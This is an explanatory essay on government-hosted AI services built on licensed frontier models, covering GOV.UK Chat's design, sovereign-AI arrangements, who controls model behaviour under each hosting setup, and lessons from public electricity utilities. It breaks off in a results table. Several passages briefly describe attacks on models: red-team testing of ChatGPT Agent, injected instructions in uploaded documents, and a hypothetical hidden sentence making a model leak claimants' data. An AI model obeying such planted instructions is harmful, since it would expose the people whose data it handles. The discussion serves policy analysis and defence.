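# Government-hosted AI built on licensed frontier models, and what it does to public leverage over developers' safety

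## Government-hosted AI and the idea of safety leverage

A government-hosted AI service is one that a public body offers under its own name, on infrastructure that it owns, rents or legally controls. Some of these services help officials search files and draft letters, while others answer citizens' questions about tax, benefits or visas. Many run on a model that the state did not make. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models). A government that wants to use one normally takes out a licence, a contract that lets it use the model while the developer keeps ownership. Officials usually cannot inspect or retrain the model.

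In March 2026, Britain opened GOV.UK Chat, a government-hosted AI service, to users of its official phone app. The United States, home of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed in September with America.gov, a chatbot built with Google that draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). A government that offers such a service buys from an industry it is also supposed to oversee. People who study these arrangements disagree about whether they give the public more or less say over how frontier models behave.

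### From a citizen's question to an answer

GOV.UK Chat is a good example of the division of labour, because the Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the British government's website, has published how it works. Suppose a newly self-employed plumber opens the app and types "How do I apply for a UTR?" (the reference number that identifies a taxpayer to the tax authority). According to GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), software in the pilot version first scans the question for anything shaped like a phone number, an email address or a payment card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise, a large language model classifies it as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance can answer, and picks a response from a fixed set.

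Guidance can answer the plumber's question, so the system searches for it. GDS has split about 100,000 pages of GOV.UK into roughly 700,000 passages. A model from Amazon converts the passages and the question into strings of numbers that represent their meaning, so the search can find a relevant passage even when the wording differs. Staff have also weighted the results by document type so that current and authoritative pages come first (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The system then sends the best passages and the question to Claude, the model that GDS licenses from Anthropic. It also sends a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions for Claude to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

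A further pass through a language model reviews Claude's draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to personal advice. Only an approved draft reaches the plumber's phone, with links to the pages it is based on and a reminder to check them. In testing, an answer took 10.7 seconds on average.

GDS controls almost every part of this chain. Its staff can change the search, rewrite the instructions or tighten the checks, and they have done all three. Claude runs inside a government account on Amazon's cloud, which limits who can see the data. But Anthropic, not GDS, trains Claude, and it determined what the model learned and which requests it tends to refuse before the model reached a British server.

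The Government Digital Service (GDS) could have built GOV.UK Chat on an open model. When a reader of its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) asked why it had not, the lead product manager, Sam Dub, replied that the team had tested several open models and had chosen the model that gave the most accurate answers within an acceptable delay. The team keeps the choice under review.

### What "sovereign AI" covers

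Governments discuss services like this one as "sovereign AI", a phrase with no settled meaning. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that people use it for national language models, domestic chip factories and laws that keep data in the country. In each case, a state is trying to gain more control over the AI that it and its citizens depend on.

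A government's options range from requiring only that data stay within its borders to training its own model from raw data, as Switzerland did with Apertus. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that the first option can satisfy the law while leaving the service dependent on foreign clouds and models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places several ways of using someone else's model between these two: paying for each request, renting a private copy, licensing and adjusting a commercial model, or adapting an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model) anyone may download and run. Control, cost and the skill required all increase along this range.

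The question of influence over frontier developers arises mainly when the state licenses a model, because only a licensee both depends on a frontier developer and negotiates with it directly. A rule about where data is stored does not affect how a model behaves. A state that trains its own model has no outside developer to influence, but it also gives up frontier capability. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that all the home-trained national models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A state that downloads an open-weight model can do as it likes with its copy without the developer's knowledge.

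### How common these arrangements are

The best-known count of sovereign AI projects is the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists government-backed projects to build computing capacity, models or datasets. The first release, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article in the newsletter consensusdrift by Pablo Chavez, one of the index's three authors. By the August update, the index had reached 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023.

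Most of these projects rely on foreign companies. In April, 31 per cent of the infrastructure and model projects disclosed no foreign partner. The updated index, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, puts that share at 37 per cent, which leaves a little over three-fifths with a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American firms are involved in roughly half of all the projects counted.

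The counting rules in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) make these percentages easy to misread when they are cited about services like GOV.UK Chat. The index excludes the United States and China. It also excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial AI for routine government use, even if the supplier has tuned the model for that use, so a ministry that simply licenses a chatbot would not appear. It counts as a "partner" any company whose technology a project cannot do without, including one that only sold the chips. Nvidia alone supplies processors to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. A country can therefore have an American partner in the index without dealing with any American model developer.

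The index shows how widely governments want more control over AI and how far American suppliers are involved in their efforts to get it. It does not give the number of public services that run on licensed frontier models, which is hard to find. Lu and colleagues note that governments disclose purchases less often than they announce national models, and think it reasonable to assume that more of these contracts exist than the public record shows.

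### Safety leverage

Safety leverage is the ability to make a developer change how it trains, tests, restricts or releases its models when it would not otherwise do so. If a company was already going to add a safeguard, a government that asked for it has not exercised leverage.

OpenAI has described how testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, found ways to attack ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers made the product safer, but mainly by supplying information rather than applying pressure, since a company has every reason to fix a flaw in its own product once it knows about it. Leverage would be visible in a harder case, such as a developer delaying a release against its commercial interest because a government insisted.

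Sovereign AI programmes mostly pursue goals other than influence over developers' safety practices. The CNAS index includes only projects that aim at national security, economic strength or the preservation of language and culture. A state can fully achieve one of these aims without gaining any leverage over safety. The same is true of data protection. Microsoft sells a cloud service, described by Meinhardt and colleagues, in which the customer holds the encryption keys and can make its data unreadable to Microsoft. This improves privacy but does not change how a model running on the service behaves. Japan's approach to sovereign AI centres on economic advantage and productivity, according to Chatham House, and a new data centre may well deliver both without any discussion of how models are tested. National security aims can even conflict with safety, since a defence ministry may want a model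 with fewer restrictions than the developer would like.

Changes can also be local or general. A local change affects only the state's own copy of a model or the software around it, while a general change affects the model that every customer gets. Everything GDS did to GOV.UK Chat was local, since the sorting, instructions and checks protect only the people who use the app. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent was a general change.

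Developers are often willing to sell local changes to their models. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would take account of the local dialect, political outlook and limits on speech (*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). According to the report, OpenAI would adjust its existing model because retraining it would cost too much. On the same day, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which offers countries adaptation to their languages, laws and customs, within red lines that OpenAI sets for every deployment, including a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction or mass surveillance.

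For safety, changing the model for all users is usually more valuable than changing only the government's copy. If a frontier model can help someone plan an attack, safeguards on the copy in a government app give little protection, since the attacker will use another copy. A government that wins many concessions for its own service may feel influential, but it has influenced only that service and has not yet changed the product that the rest of the world uses.

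### Two opposing expectations

One view is that running an AI service gives a government more leverage over the developer. Officials who operate a model every day learn what it gets wrong and collect evidence, so a supplier can no longer satisfy them with a sales presentation. The government also becomes a large customer, which gives the supplier reason to heed its wishes, and it offers citizens an alternative to private chatbots. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, makes a version of this case. It urges governments to invest in skilled staff, keep credible fallbacks in case outside access fails, and pool their demand, because suppliers will favour countries whose demand is strong and coordinated.

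The British pilots lend this some support. More than 10,000 people put 26,000 questions to GOV.UK Chat, and accuracy rose from 76 per cent at the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent. Users made 508 attempts to trick the system into an improper answer, all of which failed. A government would be unlikely to learn as much from a supplier's marketing material, but most of this knowledge is about GDS's own application. GDS credits part of the gain in accuracy to advances in the underlying models, which its suppliers made. The state can also learn about frontier models without running a public chatbot. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a voluntary arrangement in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, works with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. GOV.UK Chat is an alternative to private provision in its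 design and its sources, but *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) says that it runs on the same language model as Anthropic's own chatbot.

The contrary expectation is that the government becomes locked in to its supplier. Staff build their routines around one company's model, citizens come to rely on the service, and leaving becomes harder. Meinhardt and colleagues see this danger in much of what American companies sell as sovereignty, because buyers gain control over where data sits and who runs the machines but become more dependent on the seller. They warn that a country would have no workable exit if OpenAI became its only gateway to frontier AI. Song and colleagues are enthusiastic about adoption but share part of this worry. They describe a trade in "sovereignty as a service", which looks like control but provides little of it.

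Investment can tie the state even more closely to the developer. MGX, an Emirati investment vehicle backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. When people so close to a government profit from a developer's growth, a rule that slows that growth costs them money.

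The pessimists then conclude that such a government will go easy on its supplier. A minister does have a reason to hesitate if punishing the company means switching off a popular public service. But this is an argument from incentives, and predicting how officials will act requires cases in which they held back or did not. The incentive is also much weaker for a government with a second model ready to run than for one that has built everything around a single supplier. GDS designed its system to accept new models as they appear, which should help, although moving to a newer Claude is much easier than leaving Anthropic.

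The two expectations are harder to separate than their supporters tend to suggest, because both start from citizens' reliance on the service. Each additional citizen who relies on it makes the state a more valuable customer, but also makes it harder for the state to leave the developer.

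## Who controls the model's behaviour under each hosting arrangement

GDS can change almost everything about GOV.UK Chat except Claude itself. Other governments divide the work with their suppliers differently, and nobody can tell how from the label "government-hosted". To find out, an agency has to look at each of the nine points where someone can change what the model does, from the choice of training data to the decision to switch the service off.

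### The nine control points

Suppose a benefits office wants an agent, meaning a model that can take actions as well as write answers, to handle claims for help with rent. The agent reads each claim, looks up the claimant's earnings, asks for missing documents and recommends whether to pay.

Much of what the agent does comes from its training data and objectives. The developer runs trillions of words through the model and adjusts its weights until it predicts them well, then trains it further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. If a payslip is missing, those rewards largely determine whether the agent guesses the figure or asks for the document. Changing the training can alter the model's behaviour on every task, for every customer who receives the new version, but it is expensive. Switzerland's Apertus took about six million hours of processor time to train, according to Lu and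 colleagues, some of whom worked on the model.

During training the developer also teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. These refusals are part of the model's weights, like everything else it has learned, so an agency cannot turn them off with a setting. Fine-tuning, a further and much smaller round of training on chosen examples, can change them. A benefits office might use it to teach the agent the layout of its decision letters. Because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, deliberately or by accident, the office would need to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

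System instructions, like the ones GDS gives Claude, do not change the model's weights. Staff can add or change a rule, such as "ask once for a missing document before recommending refusal", in minutes. The model will usually follow the rule but is not guaranteed to, and a claimant may override it by hiding a contrary instruction in an uploaded letter.

Filters, such as GDS's checks on questions and draft answers, can catch a dangerous answer even when the model fails to refuse, and engineers can adjust them quickly. But a filter that is too strict also causes harm, for example by blocking a claimant who mentions violence at home as the reason for moving.

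Tool permissions are the most dependable control available to an agency that licenses its model, because ordinary software enforces them. They determine which databases the agent can read and which actions it can carry out. An agent without permission to stop a payment cannot stop one, even if a claimant or its own faulty reasoning leads it to try.

Logs record what the agent received, wrote and did. Keeping them doesn't change the agent's answers, but an office without them will struggle to find out why the agent recommended refusing a particular claim. The last two control points are the power to decide when a new version replaces the old one and when the old one stops working, and the power to shut down the whole service.

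### Five ways to host a model

An agency can start most quickly by using the developer's public interface. It pays for each request and needs almost no hardware, but the developer runs the filters, handles the traffic and chooses which versions to keep. Lu and colleagues warn that a supplier may raise its prices, change the system's performance or suspend the service without notice.

A dedicated region of a commercial cloud gives the agency more protection. In some of these products, the American cloud company owns and runs the data centre but adds technical limits on where data can go. In others, a local company runs it. Meinhardt and colleagues give two French examples: S3NS, which the Thales group controls and which uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture that uses Microsoft's. Both aim to put French data beyond the reach of American legal demands. Amazon's European Sovereign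 Cloud falls between the two designs because Amazon owns it but residents of the European Union operate it.

Governments with secret or especially sensitive work can go further and run a model on a network with no outside connection. Google sells such a system, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, on hardware it supplies (Sambi, 2026). Google's Gemini models became generally available on it in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies among the early customers.

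Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, Google offers its generative models only on systems that it operates, and does not license them to the customer. The customer may send requests to the models but may not download any part of them, and must delete any Google models on its systems when the contract ends. The customer therefore gets less than a licensed copy, which is how people often describe this arrangement.

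Anthropic says control is divided differently for Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. In April 2026 it told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed the model, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

A state that runs an open-weight model on its own servers holds the weights and can change them, but it starts from another organisation's training. Singapore's SEA-LION models show how much a state can inherit this way. The team trained the first version from scratch, partly because the licence on Meta's original Llama model barred commercial use, and built later versions on open models with looser licences. For one of these, the team continued training a Llama 3 model on about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Lu and colleagues. Meta had already used about 15 trillion,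 so Singapore's share of this general training was a little over one per cent. A small amount of well-chosen training can change a model's manner considerably, but most of what this one had learned came from data that Meta selected.

Only a state that trains its own model holds every control point. It must also do all the work, including training the model to refuse requests, testing those refusals against attack and retraining the model as it becomes outdated. The Apertus team started from raw data because it wanted to respect the rights of data owners and show that a public body could build a large model responsibly.

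The table shows who normally holds each point of control. Contracts differ, particularly for the two commercial arrangements on the left, so an agency should check every entry against its own contract.

| Control point | Developer's public interface | Dedicated cloud region | Disconnected government network | Open-weight model on state servers | State-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and objectives | Developer | Developer | Developer | Original developer | State |
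| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer | Developer | Original developer, until the state retrains the model | State |
| Fine-tuning | State, if the developer offers it | State, if the developer offers it | State, if the contract allows it; Google owns any tuned version of its models | State | State |
| System instructions | State | State | State | State | State |
| Filters | Developer; state can add its own | Developer or cloud company; state can add its own | Google for Gemini, though the state may loosen some | State | State |
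| Tool permissions | State | State | State | State | State |
| Logs | Developer and state | State, and the cloud operator as far as the contract allows | State, and any company operating the system on site | State | State |
| Updates and retirement | Developer | Developer, though the state can often keep a version for a time | Google operates Gemini; Anthropic says it needs the military's permission to alter Claude | State | State |
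| Switching off | State or developer | State, developer or cloud operator | State; Google may also suspend Gemini | State | State |

### What changes when the hardware moves

The state gains control over data, access and logs as hosting moves from the public interface to the disconnected network. The top two rows do not change, because the weights arrive as a finished file. The people who run the facility can decide who connects to the model and can shut it down. They cannot edit the file to make the model more patient with late paperwork, for example, because nobody knows which of the billions of numbers to alter. That change would require more training, and the developer decides whether to permit it.

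The two sides disputed this limit in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic said it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks (Newsday, 2026). The government's lawyers replied that the company might have built restrictions into the software without the government's knowledge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

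Both claims can be true, because a developer that loses all access to a copy on delivery may already have determined how that copy will respond to a certain kind of order. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it. Testing is a real safeguard, but it finds only the behaviour that testers think to provoke. In September 2026 the court upheld the label by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month before that ruling, a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

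OpenAI agreed to very different terms with the same customer. The company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models in classified settings for all lawful purposes, but only through a cloud service. OpenAI runs and updates the filters, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the military. OpenAI argues that this lets it check for forbidden uses instead of relying on the customer's promise. Both developers supplied models for classified work, but OpenAI kept continuous control over the safeguards, while the other says it gave up even the ability to monitor use. An agency would miss this difference if it asked only where the servers are.

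Another organisation's administrators may control some functions of a machine even when it sits in the agency's own building. Google also sells a version of its system that stays connected to the outside. When Google released a preview in September 2025, customers could not disable a project or service on it themselves and had to contact their Google representative. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) list this as a known problem. Customers could still have cut the power, but that would have stopped everything on the machine, and an office with one misbehaving agent would rather stop only that agent.

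Meinhardt and colleagues base their warning about dependence on American suppliers on a survey of the main sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. By June 2026 they had counted 25 countries with Nvidia "AI factories" (ready-made data centres for AI) and 18 OpenAI country partnerships. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which the researchers read as an admission that the companies' European customers are still exposed to American law. Smaller firms that advertise a national alternative usually depend on foreign parts too. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, relies on Nvidia's chips.

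Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to the Stanford institute that published the study, and one of the researchers advises Google. The money is unlikely to explain the findings, which are unwelcome to those companies. A more serious limitation is that the team worked from public announcements, many of them the companies' own, so the study is better evidence of what the companies advertise than of what any government obtained in its contract. It also leaves disconnected systems off its maps because governments disclose so little about them.

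Nearly all the control the state gains in the table is over its own deployment, which limits its leverage over developers' safety. Moving to a sealed network gives a ministry no more influence over the next model's training, and it can also remove a safeguard. A developer that sees the traffic on its public interface can look for signs of misuse and cut off the user responsible. If the developer cannot see into the sealed network, only the state can do this, and the state may itself be responsible for some of the misuse.

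### Freezing a version

Major commercial developers replace or withdraw their models within months to about a year, according to Lu and colleagues. This is a problem for a benefits office that has tested one version on thousands of old claims and knows roughly how often it errs. The next version may be better on average but treat irregular earnings differently, so that two cleaners with the same shifts and rent receive different recommendations a week apart. By renting a private copy, the office can avoid unexpected changes and keep its test results valid. Engineers call this pinning or freezing a version.

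A freeze also stops good changes. Suppose researchers discover a sentence that, when hidden in an uploaded document, makes the model reveal other claimants' details. The developer trains a new version that resists the trick and moves its public customers onto it. The frozen copy in the benefits office remains vulnerable, and once the researchers publish the sentence, many more people know how to attack it. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent reached users at once, but on a sealed network someone has to carry a fix in and install it before it takes effect.

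An agency can avoid part of this dilemma by freezing the model's weights while still allowing updates to the filters. Under the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI can update its filters separately from the model. A benefits office with a similar arrangement could block the known attack the day it was discovered, then test the new model on old claims for a month before switching over. Filters work well against attacks with a recognisable form, but they do little against subtle errors of judgement, such as repeatedly mistaking overtime for regular pay, because no single answer looks wrong.

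The supplier also limits how long a freeze can last. Google Cloud's published terms require customers who run its disconnected software themselves to install each new release within 30 days of being notified. Google can end maintenance of any software with a year's notice, and it can require an upgrade sooner for a serious security risk. The 30-day rule does not cover Gemini, because Google operates that part of the system. A customer that wants to know when its version of Gemini will change therefore needs a separate promise from Google.

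Once the state has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot withdraw it, which makes it attractive as a fallback. However, the developer does not have to repair it either. The state can keep the same version for ten years if it wishes, but it would have to find and fix any weaknesses that emerge in that time itself.

### Who should have the final say

The table shows who holds each control point, but people disagree about who should. One argument for the developer is that the company that trained a model usually discovers its dangerous abilities first and can learn from failures across all its customers. OpenAI acted on this reasoning when it kept full discretion over its safeguards in a contract with the US military. One objection is that voters did not choose OpenAI. Another is that a developer does not know the law, the budget or the individual cases that a public office deals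 with every day.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for strong checks before developers release them. Amodei runs Anthropic, so his rules would cover his own company as well as its rivals. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, because he believes neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

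In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) makes the strongest case for giving the final say to the organisation that uses the model. Wang argues that whoever authorises an action and bears its consequences should decide whether it goes ahead. If an agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm, for example, the developer may know a great deal about the model, but it cannot know whether the firm is an approved recipient or who is allowed to make an exception. Wang warns that a developer with the last word in such cases would have "authority without consequence".

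To support this, Wang compares official AI rules and guidance from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. The European rules put the most weight on developers, while the American, Singaporean and Japanese documents lean towards the organisations that use AI. None gives developers sole authority. The comparison is fair evidence of what governments have written, but it doesn't show who makes better decisions. Wang also scores developer control and user control against six criteria, and user control scores higher on five. Wang chose both the criteria and the scores, and the paper promotes an approval system from the same line of work, a possible source of bias that Wang acknowledges.

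Wang is not quite right to treat Amodei as a leading advocate of authority for developers, since Amodei's essay gives the government the power to block a release. The two also disagree less than Wang suggests. Wang accepts that the decision to release a dangerous capability should be made well before any customer is involved, and Amodei does not ask for developers to approve their customers' everyday decisions.

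This division of labour works for the benefits office. Its staff cannot judge whether the model behind their agent could help a stranger attack a power station, so they need someone to have tested for that before release. The office should decide, without the developer's involvement, whether a cleaner with irregular shifts loses her rent support, because that depends on benefits law and the facts of her case. Wang's approval system would help with such decisions. Before the agent could stop a payment, the software would record the proposed action and the assumptions behind it, and obtain any approval the office requires. It would add the outcome afterwards.

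A supplier's standard terms can conflict with this division. Google Cloud forbids customers of its disconnected product to use generative AI in an online service that people under 18 are likely to use, and it may suspend customers immediately if it suspects a breach. If 17-year-olds who live alone could claim rent support, a rule written in California would determine whether the office could let them claim it through the agent. Google may have good reasons to be cautious about children, but a legislature has presumably already decided who may claim.

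Wang's principle has a problem when we consider who bears the consequences. If the agent is wrong, the cleaner may lose her home, while the office may only lose an appeal. Taken seriously, the principle would give her some authority, through a right to an explanation and to a decision by a human official. Amodei proposes that people facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, which fits her situation better than anything in Wang's paper.

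A model that regularly mistakes overtime for hidden income could still pass Amodei's tests in all four areas, because the error has nothing to do with weapons, hacking or loss of control. The office might notice the error after a few hundred appeals, and could remove the agent's power to recommend refusals that same afternoon. But the error comes from the model's training, which the office doesn't control. To have it corrected there, the office must persuade the developer to change a product that may be selling well to everyone else.

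## Whether the state should run the service: evidence from public utilities

Supporters of government-hosted AI expect a state that runs its own service to be better at persuading developers. These services are too new to show whether they are right. But governments have sold electricity and water for more than a century, often alongside private companies they also regulated, and researchers have compared the results.

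### Roosevelt's yardstick

By 1930, ten holding companies (companies that exist to own others) held three-quarters of the American electricity industry, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Here’s How FDR Explained Making Electricity Public*. State commissions were responsible for keeping prices fair. Franklin Roosevelt, then running for president, argued in his *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities* (1932) that many of these commissions had failed. He said that the companies had often chosen the commissioners, and that some commissions acted as umpires between company and customer when they should have acted for the public.

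Roosevelt wanted any community that disliked its private supplier to have the right, after a vote, to set up its own, but he did not propose that government take over the industry. He expected this right to discipline private companies in two ways. A public plant would be a "yardstick", because a government that made and sold electricity would know what it cost and could tell whether a private company's price was fair. The right to build such a plant would be a "birch rod" in the cupboard, which a parent rarely needs because the child knows it is there. A government can have the information a public plant provides without the threat to build one, or the threat without the information.

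Yardstick competition came to mean judging private firms by a public firm's cost and quality. *Yardstick Competition*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, points out that the public firm need not compete for the same customers and can give regulators a standard while operating elsewhere. Reavis (2007), in *The History of Economic Thought Surrounding the Public Utility Holding Company Act*, a student history of the period, describes an early attempt in Crisp County, Georgia. A public utility opened there with prices 10 to 15 per cent below those of the private Georgia Power Company, and soon advertised that it was halving its prices. The state commission ordered Georgia Power to explain why it should not make the same cut across the state, but the company won a court injunction that kept the commission from acting on the comparison.

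In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams along the Tennessee River and sold the power. It charged roughly what the electricity cost to produce, about 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, when the national average was 5.5 cents. Reavis reports that private companies had to lower their prices in response. The federal government also lent money to towns that wanted to build competing plants, and in some towns the private company cut its rates as soon as the town applied.

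The Authority's prices were an obviously flawed yardstick for private companies' prices. Private companies paid taxes and higher interest. The Authority's dams also controlled floods and let boats through, so its accountants had to decide how much of each dam's cost to assign to electricity. A low price could therefore reflect good management or an accounting choice that assigned too little of the cost to electricity. Financial History (2022) calls the yardstick "unworkable", yet describes the Authority as a strong counterbalance to the private companies by 1940. The threat of a public alternative apparently did more to restrain the companies than price comparisons did.

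*Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition* (Emmons 1993) tested the policy statistically and found that it produced better results than the traditional method of granting a company a monopoly and regulating it. Competition from public plants, actual or threatened, reduced both prices and monopoly profits, while the parallel campaign to break up the holding companies had no measurable effect on prices. Emmons (1997) followed up with data from 1930 and 1942 on utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people, estimating supply and demand together because price affects how much electricity people use, and how much they use affects the cost of supplying it. The study found that regulation, public ownership and competition all lowered prices.

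Large cities were not typical, however. Municipalities owned about half of all American electric utilities in 1932 but produced only 5 per cent of the electricity, so most municipal utilities must have been small. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2016) draws on prices from more than 15,000 markets, which covered nearly all the electricity sold to American homes. The difference between what a typical household paid municipal and private suppliers was already small in 1935 and had almost vanished by 1940.

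Similar prices are compatible with Roosevelt's argument, because if the threat of public ownership worked, private companies would match the public price to avoid losing the town. Kitchens and Jaworski interpret their result this way. They think private companies kept prices down because a town could replace them, and public utilities did so because voters could punish them and private supply was growing. But prices could also be similar if ownership had never mattered much. Studies of efficiency do not settle the question either. Geddes (1998), in *Public Utilities*, reviewed estimates ranging from a 5 per cent advantage for private electricity companies to a 33 per cent advantage for public ones, and the later studies mostly found no significant difference.

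The electricity record therefore supports having a believable alternative more than it supports public operation for its own sake. Governments buying AI differ from Roosevelt's towns in two ways. A household in 1932 could buy electricity from only one company, whereas a ministry can choose between several frontier developers, so it needs a public competitor less to keep prices down. But a town could afford a small power station, while a ministry cannot credibly threaten to train a frontier model. The national models that CNAS counted were all far behind the frontier.

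A service like GOV.UK Chat provides a partial yardstick. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has published its accuracy and response times, so a local council can compare them with what a private chatbot seller promises. The Tennessee Valley Authority could provide a fuller one because it built the dams and knew what generating power involved. GDS buys Claude's answers ready-made, so its staff do not learn from running the service what the training cost, which safety tests Anthropic considered and dropped, or how much longer a more careful release would have taken.

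### Towns that bought power from a rival

GDS has more in common with the American towns that owned their poles and wires but bought electricity from someone else. Some of those towns learned how much they depended on the seller's goodwill. The best-known dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), and the details here come from FindLaw's copy of the opinion.

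Otter Tail sold electricity to the residents of 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, 91 per cent of the towns in its area. Each town had granted the company a franchise for 10 to 20 years. When the franchise expired, the town could vote to distribute electricity itself. A town that did so had to buy power wholesale and bring it in over long-distance lines, and in most places the only suitable lines belonged to Otter Tail.

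Elbow Lake in Minnesota and Hankinson in North Dakota both voted to leave the power company Otter Tail, which refused to sell them wholesale power. A federal agency and several cooperatives were willing to supply them, but Otter Tail refused to carry that power over its lines. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant and then persuaded the Federal Power Commission to order a connection. Hankinson also applied to the Commission, but withdrew while its case was pending and renewed Otter Tail's franchise. Two South Dakota towns, Colman and Aurora, could get power over other lines, so Otter Tail turned to lawsuits. A town paid for its new system with bonds, which it could not sell while a lawsuit might make them worthless. Between 1945 and 1970, twelve towns fought over whether to replace the company, and three succeeded in replacing it.

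The Court ruled 4–3 that Otter Tail had broken antitrust law by using its control of the lines to keep out competitors. It upheld an order requiring the company to sell wholesale power to the towns and to carry power from others, and sent the question of the lawsuits back to the lower court. In 1935 Congress had considered making every utility carry power for anyone who reasonably asked, but had dropped the idea. The majority took this to mean that Congress had left the matter to ordinary business dealings, where antitrust law applies. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in part, thought that Congress had decided against such a duty and that judges should not impose it.

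A regulated electricity company has to meet all demand at the regulated price, according to a Cato Institute history of the industry. AI developers have no general duty of this kind. Nobody regulates the price of a frontier model, and a developer can normally decline a customer. Any duty it has to a ministry comes mainly from their contract.

Competition law might help in an extreme case, but a ministry would have trouble repeating the towns' success. It would have to show that the developer had monopoly power, which is hard when two or three rivals sell comparable models, and that the developer refused to supply it in order to protect that position. A company that stops supplying a police force because of mass surveillance has a different motive, even if it also sells a rival product. American courts have also become more cautious. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court declined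 to make a telephone company share its network on better terms. It distinguished Otter Tail, which had refused some customers a service it already sold to others. That distinction would help a ministry, since developers sell their models widely, but it would not make up for the lack of a monopoly.

Some governments can solve this through legislation. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill certain government orders first. A government whose supplier is abroad has no such power, and the supplier's own government may cut off the supply. In June 2026, American officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its most capable models over a security flaw, and imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw them entirely, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. A foreign ministry would have lost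 access when everyone else did, however good its contract was.

A broad duty to supply might not be good for safety anyway, because a developer that had to serve every government could not refuse one that intended to use its model for repression. A narrower duty would address the problem the towns faced by letting the developer leave only after a fixed notice period, and never in response to the state's enforcement of its safety laws. Even that protection might come too late if a ministry had to go to court for it. The Court accepted the towns' legal argument, but by then Hankinson had gone back to Otter Tail.

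### How public operators treat safety rules

All the electricity studies so far measured price or efficiency. Safety leverage depends more on how public operators, and the officials who regulate them, treat rules that protect other people. The evidence on this is less favourable to public operation.

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities that do the same work under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 346 of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 186 of them public. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used data from 2010 to 2013 on all 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people, nearly nine in ten of which were public. They controlled for size, earlier violations, state, and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county.

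| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital broke air pollution rules during the year | 9 per cent more likely | Yes |
| Power plant or hospital committed a high-priority violation | 20 per cent more likely | Yes |
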